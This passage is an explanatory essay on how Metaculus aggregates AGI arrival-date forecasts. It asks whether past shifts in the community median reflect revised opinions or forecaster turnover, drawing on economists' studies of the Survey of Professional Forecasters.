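# Changing Forecasters and AGI Forecast Trends: Did People Change Their Minds, or Did Different People Forecast?

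## How does Metaculus turn many forecasts into one AGI date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when such a system will exist and how to test whether one does. One of the most widely quoted estimates of the date comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can volunteer to forecast future events and be scored for accuracy. For each question, Metaculus publishes one running forecast, the community prediction, which it computes from its users' individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' overview of its method, lists the question of when AGI will arrive among the site's most cited questions.

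The community prediction for AGI can move because forecasters change their minds, but also because new people join a question, others leave, or old forecasts lose weight to newer ones. Readers often assume that forecasters have changed their minds. A revision is a change that one person makes to their own earlier forecast. A composition effect is the part of a change in the community prediction that comes from who is in the group. Metaculus does not openly publish the individual records behind its AGI questions, so outsiders have to work out from the curve whether a move reflects revisions or a composition effect.

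Metaculus's help page explains forecast withdrawal with an example that also shows a pure composition effect. Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast on a yes-or-no question that stays open for five days. Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws at the end of day 3. Cedar joins on day 2 and forecasts 20% until the question closes. The community prediction is 70% on the first day, 60% on the next two and 50% on the last two. It falls by 20 points although nobody changes their forecast, so someone who saw only the community prediction could mistake the fall for a loss of confidence. Cedar's arrival lowers it by ten points, and Bailey's withdrawal lowers it by another ten. Bailey's withdrawal has this effect even though Bailey held the middle forecast, because the community prediction then becomes the midpoint between Alex's and Cedar's forecasts.

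Each AGI question has well over a thousand forecasters, and people enter ranges of dates, so combining their forecasts takes more arithmetic.

### What a forecaster enters, and how long it counts

Forecasters enter a single probability for a yes-or-no question, but for a date question they enter a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they think each possible date is. They draw the curve with sliders, one of which moves the peak while others change the shape, and they can combine up to five weighted components to make a more complicated curve. For example, someone who thinks AGI will either come within a few years or stall for decades can enter a curve with two humps. The page then reports the curve's median (the date by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance of happening), along with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

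Many date questions also let forecasters put probability beyond the last date on the scale. On the AGI questions, that means any date after about 2199, which is the closest option to "never". In the pooled forecasts from 2025, this probability was between 1% and 3%.

Once a user enters a distribution, it becomes their standing forecast and counts towards the community prediction until they replace or withdraw it, or until Metaculus withdraws it automatically after a set time. A question's forecaster pool at a given moment is everyone with a standing forecast on it, which can include users who have not opened the page for a long time.

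When a user withdraws, their forecast no longer counts toward the community prediction from that moment on, and their score stops accruing. Earlier community predictions don't change, so last year's still includes everyone who had a standing forecast at the time. As a result, two points on the same chart line can come from largely different sets of people, and the line doesn't show when the forecasters changed.

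Users can also reaffirm, which means entering the same forecast again. Metaculus introduced a button for this in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*. Reaffirming doesn't affect a user's score, but it makes an old forecast count as a recent one. Metaculus asked users to do it because the aggregate gives recent forecasts more weight and should be more accurate when forecasts are fresh. A user who hasn't changed their forecast can therefore still move the community prediction, by an amount that depends on the weighting rule.

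### Two questions with different finishing lines

Metaculus runs two long-lived questions on the arrival date, and people who quote "the Metaculus AGI forecast" do not always say which they mean.

The weak AGI question, the older of the two, opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system. To qualify, a single software system must be able to pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences that call for common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

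The general AI question opened on 23 August 2020 with harder criteria. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari (or something equivalent) from human-readable instructions, and average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled. The Ferrari task sets this question furthest apart because it requires robotics, so a forecaster who expects very capable software soon can still give a late date.

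The stated aim of the weak AGI question, preserved in a repost of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), was to narrow the spread in survey forecasts. Its text cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave "high level machine intelligence" an even chance by 2040, while a fifth put the even-chance date at 2100 or later. Another survey it cites had a middle range running from 2040 to well past 2100. By August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus community's distribution for weak AGI ran only from January 2026 to June 2030, although weak AGI is an easier target than what the surveys asked about.

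The title of the Metaculus question has changed too. An earlier version was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". People who forecast then and never returned saw a title that suggests a higher bar than the current one, though they may well have forecast based on the detailed criteria anyway. The title change is another reason early and late forecasters on the same question can differ even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

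### The weighting rule

According to its help page, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. It then combines them, weighting each in proportion to e^(√n), so newer forecasts count more.

With two forecasters, the older one gets a weight of e^1, about 2.7, and the newer one e^(√2), about 4.1, so the newer forecast carries 60% of the total. (The figures for Alex, Bailey and Cedar ignore this. They are plain medians. On day 4 a median that gave Cedar's newer forecast 60% of the weight would land on Cedar's 20% rather than halfway between Cedar and Alex.) With only two people the tilt towards the newer forecast is mild. It becomes steep as the queue lengthens, because the weights at the far end of a long queue are enormous compared with those at the start. Adding up the weights for three sizes of pool gives the following:

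| Standing forecasts | Weight of the single newest | Newest forecasts with about half the weight | Their exact weight | Their share of the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.4% | 12 | 49.8% | 12% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 22 | 49.7% | 7.3% |
| 1,800 | 1.2% | 57 | 50.0% | 3.2% |

The last line uses the current size of the AGI questions. If all 1,800 people still have a standing forecast, the 57 who forecast most recently have as much weight as the other 1,743 combined. The 900 who forecast least recently have about three millionths of the weight between them. The number of forecasters Metaculus displays may include people who have since withdrawn. If so, the true pool is smaller and the newest 57 have a little more than half the weight.

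A smaller share of forecasters can swing a larger pool because of the square root in the weighting formula. In a pool of N, the forecast k places behind the newest has a weight smaller than the newest one's by a factor of e^(√N − √(N−k)). When k is small next to N, the exponent is close to k/(2√N), so the weight falls by a nearly constant proportion at each place and halves after about 1.39 × √N places. The forecasts within that distance carry roughly half of the total weight. For a pool of 1,800 people, this approximation gives 59 forecasts, against 57 by direct addition. For 100 people it gives 14 against 12, so it is less accurate for small pools. When the pool quadruples, the number of recent forecasters who hold half the weight only doubles, so their share of the pool halves.

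Metaculus wants roughly this behaviour. Its help page describes an aggregate that responds to big changes in opinion without jumping at every outlier. A count that grows with the square root of the number of forecasters is a compromise between two simpler rules. If Metaculus gave every standing forecast equal weight, it would take hundreds of new or updated forecasts to move the aggregate much on a large question, and forecasts from years ago would hold it in place. If it counted only, say, the latest ten, any ten people could set the aggregate. Under the actual rule, about sixty people can do so on the AGI questions.

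A forecast's weight depends on how many people have forecast since, not on how much time has passed. Metaculus therefore speaks loosely when it calls the community prediction a "time-weighted aggregation" in *Less Noise, More Truth*. If nobody forecasts on a question for a year, the newest forecast keeps its full 1.2% weight. If sixty people forecast in the week after a striking product release, everyone who forecast before them loses about half of their influence within that week. The curve is therefore most open to change when AI is in the news and people new to the question are most likely to arrive.

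The community prediction also ignores skill, so a first-time user and a forecaster with a ten-year record get the same weight if their forecasts have the same position in order of recency. Metaculus used to maintain a separate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which calibrated and weighted each user individually, but retired it in November 2024. The published AGI dates are community predictions, which exclude bots by default.

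A revision also makes the user's forecast one of the most recent, so the new value counts for far more than the old one did. Suppose someone forecast 2045 in 2021 and returns in 2025 to enter 2035. The community prediction gains a 2035 forecast with a weight of about 1.2% and loses a 2045 forecast whose weight had shrunk almost to nothing. Most of the effect on the curve comes from the person's return. If the person had entered 2045 again, the curve would still have moved, but toward later dates if the other recent forecasters expected AGI sooner.

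The second case, reaffirmation, can have a large effect. In a pool of 100, the twelve people with the oldest forecasts together carry about 0.04% of the weight. If all twelve reaffirm on the same afternoon, they become the newest twelve and carry 49.8%. The community prediction may then move by years, even though none of them has changed their mind. This need not happen on the AGI questions, where users reaffirm for their own reasons at their own times. But people do not reaffirm at random. Reaffirming earns no points, so the users most likely to do it are those who still care about the question, and their views on AI probably differ from those of users who lost interest.

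### From a thousand distributions to one date

On a yes-or-no question the community prediction is a weighted median of the users' probabilities. Date questions need something else, because each user has entered a whole curve. Here the weights apply to the curves: Metaculus takes a weighted average of all the distributions, and the headline date is the median of the result. In symbols, if F_n(t) is the probability that forecaster n gives to AGI arriving by date t, and w_n is that forecaster's weight, the community's probability for date t is

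F(t) = Σ w_n F_n(t) / Σ w_n

and the published date is the t at which F(t) reaches one half. Researchers who work with Metaculus data pool forecasts in the same way. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of Metaculus forecasts on the monkeypox epidemic, built its group forecast as a weighted combination of the individual densities, except that it gave every forecaster an equal weight.

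The published AGI date is therefore the median of a pooled distribution, which can differ from the date that the median forecaster would name. Suppose three forecasters have equal weight. The first spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2033, the second from 2030 to 2050, and the third from 2040 to 2080. Their own medians are 2030, 2040 and 2060. At the start of 2040, their probabilities that AGI has arrived are 100%, 50% and 0%, which average to 50%, so the pooled median is 2040, the same as the second forecaster's. If the third forecaster becomes less certain and spreads the probability from 2030 to 2090, that forecaster's median is still 2060, but the pooled median moves to the middle of 2037.

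Here the group's date moved two and a half years earlier only because the most sceptical member became less sure. This was certainly a revision, but whether to call it a change of mind is partly a matter of taste. A journalist might report that forecasters "now expect AGI sooner", but none of the three would say that about their own best guess.

Pooling also lets a small group of recent forecasters move the date. Suppose the newest 57 people in a pool of 1,800 all put their entire probability before 2030. They carry half the weight, so the pooled probability of AGI before 2030 is at least 50%, and the published median cannot be later than 2030, whatever the other 1,743 believe. No real group of newcomers would be so uniform or so sure, but a few dozen who lean moderately one way can still move the date by a year or more, particularly when the distribution is long and flat around its middle.

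### The two medians so far

Copies of the question pages, stored at different times, give readings of both curves. For the weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), there are copies from 18 July 2025 and six weeks later, and an undated one that is probably from 2024, since it shows fewer forecasters. For the general AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), there are copies from February 2025, though that reading may be older, and August 2025, and an undated one with fewer forecasters than either. The page that carries Anthony's question gives both forecast dates as of October 2025, Longterm Wiki gives the general AI date as of March 2026, and Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gives both as of 26 July 2026. The sharp fall of the weak AGI median in April 2022 came before all of these readings.

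| Date of reading | Weak AGI: median | Weak AGI: forecasters | General AI: median | General AI: forecasters | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undated, probably 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 1,523 | 31 Jul 2032 | – | Metaculus |
| Undated, before Feb 2025 | – | – | 29 Nov 2031 | 1,421 | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 or earlier | – | – | 4 Apr 2030 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1,663 | – | – | Metaculus |
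| 9 Aug 2025 | – | – | Jul 2032 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 1,674 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | about 1,700 | Jun 2033 | about 1,800 | Anthony |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | – | Sep 2032 | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | about 1,800 | Oct 2032 | about 1,900 | Metaculus question list |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weak AGI moved ten months later, while the median for general AI moved eight months earlier. If forecasters on both questions had only become more or less optimistic about the pace of AI, the two dates should have moved in the same direction. Perhaps people learned something specific to one set of criteria, or different people were active on the two pages, but we can't tell which from the medians.

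The median date for weak AGI has also come no closer. It was a little under 20 months away at the end of August 2025, 23 and a half months away at the end of October, and 25 months away in July 2026. Over the full eleven months, the published date moved sixteen months later. A forecaster's median will move later like this even if their view of the pace of progress never changes, because each month without a qualifying system rules out some of the earliest dates and shifts their probability to later ones.

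Reaffirming an old forecast works badly for questions about dates. An old probability on a yes-or-no question can still be sensible, but an old distribution over dates becomes wrong as time passes. On 31 August 2025, the community put a quarter of its probability for weak AGI before 9 January 2026. Someone with that personal forecast who reaffirmed it in July 2026, because their opinion hadn't changed, would have put more than a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. The forecast would count as fresh, and it would pull the community's median earlier than the person could have meant.

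A median date alone can miss changes in the rest of the distribution. Between 18 July and 31 August 2025, the weak AGI median moved thirteen days earlier, while the 25th percentile moved twelve days later, the 75th moved almost a month later, and the probability that Metaculus shows beyond the year 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. The total number of forecasters rose by only eleven. If those eleven had been the only people to forecast in that period, they would have carried about 13% of the weight, enough to produce changes of this size without anyone else revising a forecast. Other users were probably active too.

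The general AI question had a larger influx of forecasters earlier that year. Between the February and August copies, its forecaster count rose from 1,499 to 1,741 and its median moved from April 2030 to July 2032. If the 242 newcomers were the last to forecast, and nobody from the old pool revised or reaffirmed after them, they carried more than 95% of the weight in August and effectively set the August date. If all the older members instead forecast again after the newcomers had arrived, the newcomers carried almost no weight and the old pool caused the two-year delay. The truth must lie somewhere between those cases, depending on the order in which some 1,700 people forecast. Metaculus knows that order, but the public page does not show it.

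## How can a change in the median be split into revisions, arrivals and departures?

Splitting a change in the community prediction means comparing the forecaster pool at two dates, person by person. Stayers have a standing forecast at both dates. Arrivals have one only at the later date, because they are new or have returned after withdrawing. Departures have one only at the earlier date.

The community prediction can then move because stayers revise their forecasts, people arrive, people leave, or the stayers' weights shift. Weights shift when some stayers reaffirm their forecasts, or when other people forecast after them and move them further back in the queue. Only revisions involve a change of mind, while arrivals and departures produce the composition effect. A weight shift is neither, since the stayers hold the same views and only their influence changes.

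### The mean splits exactly

For a weighted mean the four parts add up to the total change. Write x₀ and x₁ for a person's forecast at the earlier and later date, w₀ and w₁ for that person's share of the total weight, and m for a reference date, which can be any date at all. The change in the mean is the sum of:

- revisions: ½(w₀ + w₁) × (x₁ − x₀), added up over the stayers
- weight shifts: (w₁ − w₀) × (½(x₀ + x₁) − m), added up over the stayers
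- arrivals: w₁ × (x₁ − m), added up over the arrivals
- departures: −w₀ × (x₀ − m), added up over the departures

We can check this by multiplying out the first two lines for one stayer, which gives w₁x₁ − w₀x₀ − m(w₁ − w₀). Over the whole group, the terms with m add up to m times the difference between the total weights at the two dates. That difference is zero because the weights sum to one at both dates, so m drops out.

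Take five people with equal weights who say 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060. The third revises to 2047, the last two leave, and two newcomers say 2030 and 2035. The mean falls from 2050 to 2039.4, which is 10.6 years. The revision explains 0.6 of those years, because one person with a fifth of the weight moved by three years. The stayers have a fifth of the weight each at both dates, so there is no weight shift. The other ten years come from arrivals and departures, and how they divide depends on m:

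| Reference date m | Revision | Arrivals | Departures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the two means (2044.7) | −0.6 | −4.88 | −5.12 | −10.6 |
| Old mean (2050) | −0.6 | −7.00 | −3.00 | −10.6 |
| New mean (2039.4) | −0.6 | −2.76 | −7.24 | −10.6 |

The midpoint is the usual compromise because it treats the two dates alike. But the data don't determine which row is right, and the choice can change the conclusion. For example, departures mattered more than arrivals in two of these rows but not in the other. The contribution from revisions is the same in all three.

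That column also relies on an unstated convention, which multiplies each revision by the average of the person's old and new weight. The convention makes no difference here, but it does on Metaculus, where a forecast gains weight when its owner revises it. For example, the returning forecaster moves from 2045 to 2035, and their weight rises from almost nothing to about 1.2%. If the mean of the 1,800 forecasts is 2033 and the old mean is the reference date, the revision moves the mean about 22 days earlier and the weight shift moves it about 31 days later. The mean therefore ends up about nine days later, even though the forecaster now expects AGI ten years sooner. If the revision were multiplied by the new weight instead of the average, it would move the mean about 44 days earlier, and the weight shift would move it about 53 days later.

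### The median does not

In the same example, the median falls from 2050 to 2040, but the median of the three people who stayed is 2045 before and after. Nearly all of the ten-year fall therefore looks like a composition effect. The exact share is harder to determine because no identity like the one above exists for a median.

Each person contributes an amount to a mean that depends on their own forecast and weight. The median is the middle forecast, so the effect of one person's revision depends on who else is in the group. In the original five, the third forecaster's forecast is the median, so revising it from 2050 to 2047 moves the median by the same amount. If the two newcomers have already joined, the median is 2045, and the same revision doesn't change it because it doesn't cross 2045. No fixed contribution for the revision would be correct in both cases. The separate effects also don't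 add up to the total change. On its own, the revision lowers the median by three years, the arrivals lower it by five and the departures lower it by five, for a sum of thirteen years, but the median actually fell by ten.

The usual remedy is to start with the old group, change one thing at a time and recompute the median after each step. The steps then sum to the total by construction, but their sizes depend on the order:

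| Order of the steps | Revision | Arrivals | Departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revision, arrivals, departures | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Revision, departures, arrivals | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| Arrivals, revision, departures | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Arrivals, departures, revision | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Departures, revision, arrivals | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Departures, arrivals, revision | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Average | −1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

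An analyst who happens to start with revisions will report that a change of mind explains 30% of the fall, and an analyst who leaves them until last will report that it explains none. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. (Stepwise recomputation has the same problem with a mean if the group changes size along the way. Here the revision is worth 0.6 years among five people, but a full year among the three who are left once the last two have gone. The identity avoids this by using only the weights that people had at the two dates.)

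Averaging over every order gives a single answer that doesn't depend on which order someone picks. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among the members of a coalition. With the weight shift as a fourth source there are 24 orders, few enough to compute easily. The average is still a convention, though, and I think the range across orders matters more. In the example, revision accounts for between zero and three of the ten years, so most of the fall came from turnover. If the range ran from one year to nine, we couldn't tell whether revision or turnover contributed more.

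Recomputing the median "without the departures" means adding back the people who left and assuming they would still give their last forecasts. Some of them would presumably have changed their minds since.

### What this means for a pooled curve

The published AGI date is the median of a distribution that pools the individual forecasts. For any fixed date, the community's probability that AGI will have arrived is a weighted mean of the individual probabilities. The four-part identity therefore applies exactly to the probability of AGI before 2030, for example, but not to the published date.

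The three forecasters in the earlier example had ranges of 2027 to 2033, 2030 to 2050 and 2040 to 2080, and their pooled median was the start of 2040. The second then becomes more sceptical and extends their range to 2060, while the third leaves and a newcomer spreads probability evenly from 2028 to 2044. The pooled probability of AGI by 2040 rises from 50% to 69.4%. The second forecaster's revision lowers it by 5.6 percentage points, and replacing the third forecaster with the newcomer raises it by 25. The pooled median moves about six years earlier, to late 2033, although the only person who changed their mind now expects AGI later.

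Dividing the parts by the average slope of the new curve between the two medians, about 3.2 points a year, converts them to years. The revision then moves the median 1.7 years later, and the exchange moves it 7.8 years earlier. Working backwards from the new median with the slope of the old curve gives 1.3 and 7.4 years instead. The two results are close here, but they can differ widely where the pooled curve is flat, because a small change in probability then covers many years. Reporting a split of an AGI forecast in points of probability at a fixed date is cleaner, and any version in years should be treated as an approximation.

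### How economists ran into the same problem

Central banks and finance ministries watch surveys of professional forecasters much as people interested in AI watch Metaculus. The best known in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. In February 2008 the bank announced that, according to 50 forecasters, growth that quarter would be 0.7%, down from 2.2% in the previous survey.

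Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked up who the 50 participants were. Of the 48 people who had answered the previous survey, 42 answered again and six did not, so eight of the 50 were new. Some of the fall could have come from pessimists replacing optimists, and readers of the announcement could not tell how much.

They illustrate the danger with four forecasters who never change their minds. Two expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so the average is 3%. If someone who said 2% misses the next survey, the average rises to 3.3%, and if someone who said 4% misses it, the average falls to 2.7%. Within each pair, one person gives a wide range and the other a narrow one, so the group can also appear more or less sure depending on who is absent.

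Whether this happens in practice depends on how many people come and go and how much they differ. Engelberg and colleagues counted an average of 34 participants per survey between 1992 and 2006. Over a year, about nine people left and about ten joined, so only about 25 answered both a given survey and the one a year later. In 2004 the survey's staff considered building a panel of people who had taken part continuously since 1999, but found that nobody had.

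Some differences between forecasters lasted for years. Each person's uncertainty, measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast distribution, had a correlation of 0.59 with their own uncertainty one year later and 0.55 after four years. Differences in the expected level of inflation faded faster, with the correlation falling from 0.48 after one year to 0.11 after four. Lasting differences are a bigger worry because, if people differed only by chance from one quarter to the next, replacing one with another would add noise to the average but wouldn't cause a lasting shift.

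Engelberg and colleagues recommend looking at individuals first. They plot each forecaster as an arrow that runs from the old forecast to the new one, with the median on one axis and the uncertainty on the other, so that a reader can see at once whether most people moved the same way. For those who insist on a single number, they compare three:

- the change in the headline median, which compares whoever answered the first time with whoever answered the second time
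- the change in the median of the people who answered both times, which is a matched panel
- the change in the median of everybody who answered at least once, with a range of possible values filled in for each missing forecast

For the expected level of inflation, the headline change and the matched change were almost identical from 1993 to 2006. For uncertainty, the two sometimes went in opposite directions. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, uncertainty fell among the people who answered both times, while the headline figure rose.

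I doubt that the reassuring part of this result carries over to AGI. Turnover can move a median only if the people who come and go disagree, and professional forecasters often agree closely about next year's inflation. In early 2004, almost all of them put it between 1% and 2%. People's forecast dates for AGI can differ by decades, so the same amount of turnover could move the median much more.

The third number needs an assumption about what the missing people would have said. Engelberg and colleagues assume that every unseen change falls within the range of changes among the people who answered twice. In the five-person example, the stayers' changes run from three years earlier to no change. The two leavers, who said 2055 and 2060, would then have said 2052 to 2055 and 2057 to 2060 at the later date. The newcomers, who said 2030 and 2035, would have said 2030 to 2033 and 2035 to 2038 at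 the earlier date. Anywhere in those ranges, the median of all seven people is 2045 at both dates. It would still be 2045 if the missing people could have moved by up to ten years in either direction. The published median therefore fell by ten years even though the median for the whole group did not change.

Real data rarely give such clear results. In the SPF, the bounds were wide and always contained the headline change, so they neither ruled it out nor confirmed it.

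Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, points out two weaknesses in the method. It treats a first-time respondent like a regular who skipped one survey, although the regular's earlier answers provide much more information. And if joiners or leavers differ systematically from the people who stay, the largest change among the stayers may be too tight a limit for them. In the SPF from 1991 to 2014, Clements found that both joiners and leavers gave less accurate probability forecasts than regulars for inflation, but not for output growth. Once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the leavers' inflation forecasts were no longer clearly worse. These results measure accuracy, not whether joiners expected higher or lower numbers, which is what would move an average.

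### When turnover does no harm

Engelberg and colleagues also argue that analysts can safely ignore turnover only if new members are a random draw from a stable population of possible forecasters and taking part is unrelated to what people believe. They found no support for either condition. From talking to the bank's staff, they got the impression that selection rested partly on subjective judgements of who was suitable. The staff could only guess that people skipped surveys because of workload or holidays. Clements cites evidence that fewer people responded to the European Central Bank's survey when uncertainty was higher.

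Both conditions look even less likely to hold on Metaculus, where forecasters choose whether to answer an AGI question. Their reasons may well include a strong opinion about AI or a recent piece of news.

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, studied turnover at the same time, but they wanted the most accurate combined forecast and did not ask whether individuals had changed their minds. The textbook way to weight experts is to regress past outcomes on their past forecasts. This requires a period when the same experts all answered, which may not exist when experts constantly enter and leave. In simulations that copied the participation pattern of the SPF, the regression methods defaulted to a plain average about a third of the time for lack of suitable records. They also excluded forecasts from anyone with too short a history.

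They tried two ways around this. One uses a model in which each person's forecast drifts slowly to estimate what people who left and later returned would have said while they were away, then applies the regression to the completed record. It helped a little in the simulations but did not beat the plain average on real data. The other corrects the plain average of whoever is present for its past bias, which requires estimating only two numbers however many forecasters there are. Using a statistical test to choose between the corrected and uncorrected averages was more accurate than always using the plain average for close to half of the 14 economic variables they examined.

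The bias correction can't be used for AGI dates because it needs a history of outcomes, and AGI has not arrived. Filling in missing forecasts is more relevant because it gives a best guess where Engelberg and colleagues would give a range. But it works only for people who come back, and it assumes their absence is unrelated to their views.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tested whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave. Among people with at least ten forecasts, those with longer records were less likely to leave. Past errors predicted departure for only a few variables, and in many of those cases more accurate people were more likely to leave. So, at least for economic forecasts, one can't assume that turnover improves a panel by removing its weakest members.

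### What an outsider can compute from Metaculus

Economists could do this work because the SPF gives each forecaster an ID number that stays the same across surveys. Engelberg and colleagues have deposited their replication data. Metaculus publishes much less data, but more than the headline curve.

According to Metaculus's documentation for its API (the interface through which programs read the site), every request needs a personal token, which users can generate in their account settings. The documentation lists a history of the community prediction in recency-weighted and unweighted versions, each with the number of forecasters contributing at the time. For date questions, each entry holds the whole pooled curve as 201 points, from which one can read the probability of AGI by any date in the range. The site's Aggregation Explorer, which displays a question's different aggregates, also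 shows the discontinued Metaculus Prediction. That forecast weighted people by their track record, so up to November 2024 one can compare the community prediction with one that gave better forecasters more weight.

API access may be more restricted than the documentation suggests. *Issue/4466/api access/manual testing* (lsabor, 2026), a draft change to the site's code from March 2026, proposes tests of who can see the community prediction through the API at five levels of permission, from "restricted" to staff, so an ordinary token may return less than the full list. The names of the data fields have also changed. *Updates to Metaculus API* (christian, 2024) announced that the community prediction would appear as "recency_weighted" and that the old field for the unweighted version would be removed, so scripts written before then need updating.

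The forecaster counts are the simplest data to use. The Metaculus API gives the number of people who have ever forecast on a question and the number who contribute to the aggregate at a given time. If the first rises by 60 over some months while the second rises from 1,740 to 1,780, then 60 people arrived and 20 more people left than came back. The total number of forecasts also helps. For example, a question on COVID-19 deaths in the API guide has 546 forecasters and 2,760 forecasts, or about five each. If the number of forecasts on an AGI question rises by 61 while 60 people arrive, at most one earlier forecaster can have revised or reaffirmed a forecast.

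Comparing the weighted and unweighted curves shows whether recent forecasters differ from the rest. MetaculR's *Advanced*, a guide to a software package for analysing Metaculus data, includes a yes-or-no question with a weighted median of 72% and an unweighted one of 78%, so the people who had forecast most recently were less confident of a yes than the group as a whole. The gap alone doesn't show whether those people were newcomers or earlier forecasters who had revised their forecasts.

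Together, though, the counts and the unweighted curve can sometimes prove that people revised. In the unweighted aggregate everyone has equal influence, so turnover can move the community's probability for a fixed date only so far. The limit is the newcomers' share of the later pool or the leavers' share of the earlier one, whichever is larger. With the 60 arrivals and 20 departures above, that is 60 out of 1,780, or 3.4 percentage points. If the unweighted probability of AGI by 2030 rose by ten points over those months, at least some of the people who were there throughout must have raised theirs. (People who return after withdrawing complicate the count, since they arrive without adding to the number who have ever forecast.)

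The general AI question between February and August 2025 would make a good test. The forecaster count rose by 242 to 1,741, so if nobody had withdrawn, newcomers could have moved the unweighted probability for any date by at most 14 points. A larger move at April 2030, the old median, would show that established forecasters had also changed their minds, but either group alone could have caused a smaller one. I have not seen anyone publish this comparison, and the headline medians can't replace it because they come from the weighted curve.

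Going beyond such limits requires records that follow each person. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay had every forecast on 650 Metaculus questions, with its time, but could not tell which forecasts came from the same person. They could detect when the distribution of new forecasts changed, and used that to decide how much weight to give older ones. But they could not tell whether many new people had arrived or many existing forecasters had revised, since either would produce a cluster of new forecasts with a different average.

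The API documentation also describes a downloadable file for each question, which contains "individual and aggregated forecasts", but only users whom Metaculus has approved can select particular people's forecasts or download a whole project at once. niplav, who maintains a collection of forecasting datasets, writes that Metaculus makes private data available to researchers on request, and has written code for handling it. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* recomputed the community prediction from only the best five, ten or up to thirty forecasters, and again from everyone else.

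The same kind of recomputation would answer the question about AGI dates. For every forecast, it needs a code, which can be anonymous, that stays the same for each person, along with the time of entry, the full distribution, and the time of any withdrawal. With this data, anyone could rebuild the pool on any two dates, remove the newcomers or restore the leavers, and report how much the answers vary with the order of these steps.

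## Did newcomers cause the drops of 2022 and 2023?

Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the median for weak AGI fell from October 2042 to January 2026, and the median for general AI fell from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article attributes the falls to recent advances, especially in language models. It also reports that 747 people had forecast on the weak AGI question, up from about 20 in early 2020. More than half had joined within the previous year, so people who never held the old view could have caused much of the fall in the weak AGI median.

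Departures can't have caused the drops, because users could not withdraw a forecast until Metaculus added that option between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to its summary of changes to the site (Metaculus, 2025). Before then, everyone who had forecast on a question kept a standing forecast on it, so the forecaster count equaled the number of standing forecasts. The remaining possible causes are new forecasters, revised forecasts and changes in the weight each forecast received.

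### The fall of April 2022

On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, that Metaculus now expected the first AGI in 2036, six years earlier than before. The figure almost certainly comes from the weak AGI question, whose earlier title also mentioned the first AGI, although the phrase sounds like the general AI question. On 20 April, a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, gave the medians as 2032 for weak AGI and 2045 for general AI. If Leong had been quoting the general AI question, its median would have moved nine years later in eight days, while people were discussing how fast it was falling. A commenter on Leong's post also put the curve's previous low in August 2020, which fits the general AI question poorly because that question only opened on 23 August.

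Scott Alexander covered the same fall in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the weak AGI median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then dropped to 2033 within a week. He called it the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

The published median for the weak AGI question was 2050 in early 2020, 2032 that August, and 2047 by October 2021. It was back to about 2043 by early spring 2022, then fell to 2039, to 2036 on 12 April, to 2033 by 18 April and to 2032 by 20 April. The early swings mean less than they seem to because the pool was very small. In a pool of 20 forecasters, the newest five have a little over half the weight.

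The forecast for the general AI question fell at about the same time, from mid-2057 to 2045 by 20 April. But people recorded forecaster counts in 2022 and 2023 only for the weak AGI question, so only that question's drop can be tested against the weighting rule.

### What people made of it at the time

Leong attributed the change to recent papers, and Alexander listed the likely ones. Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, an image generator. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had argued that AI developers could train better models with the same amount of computing power.

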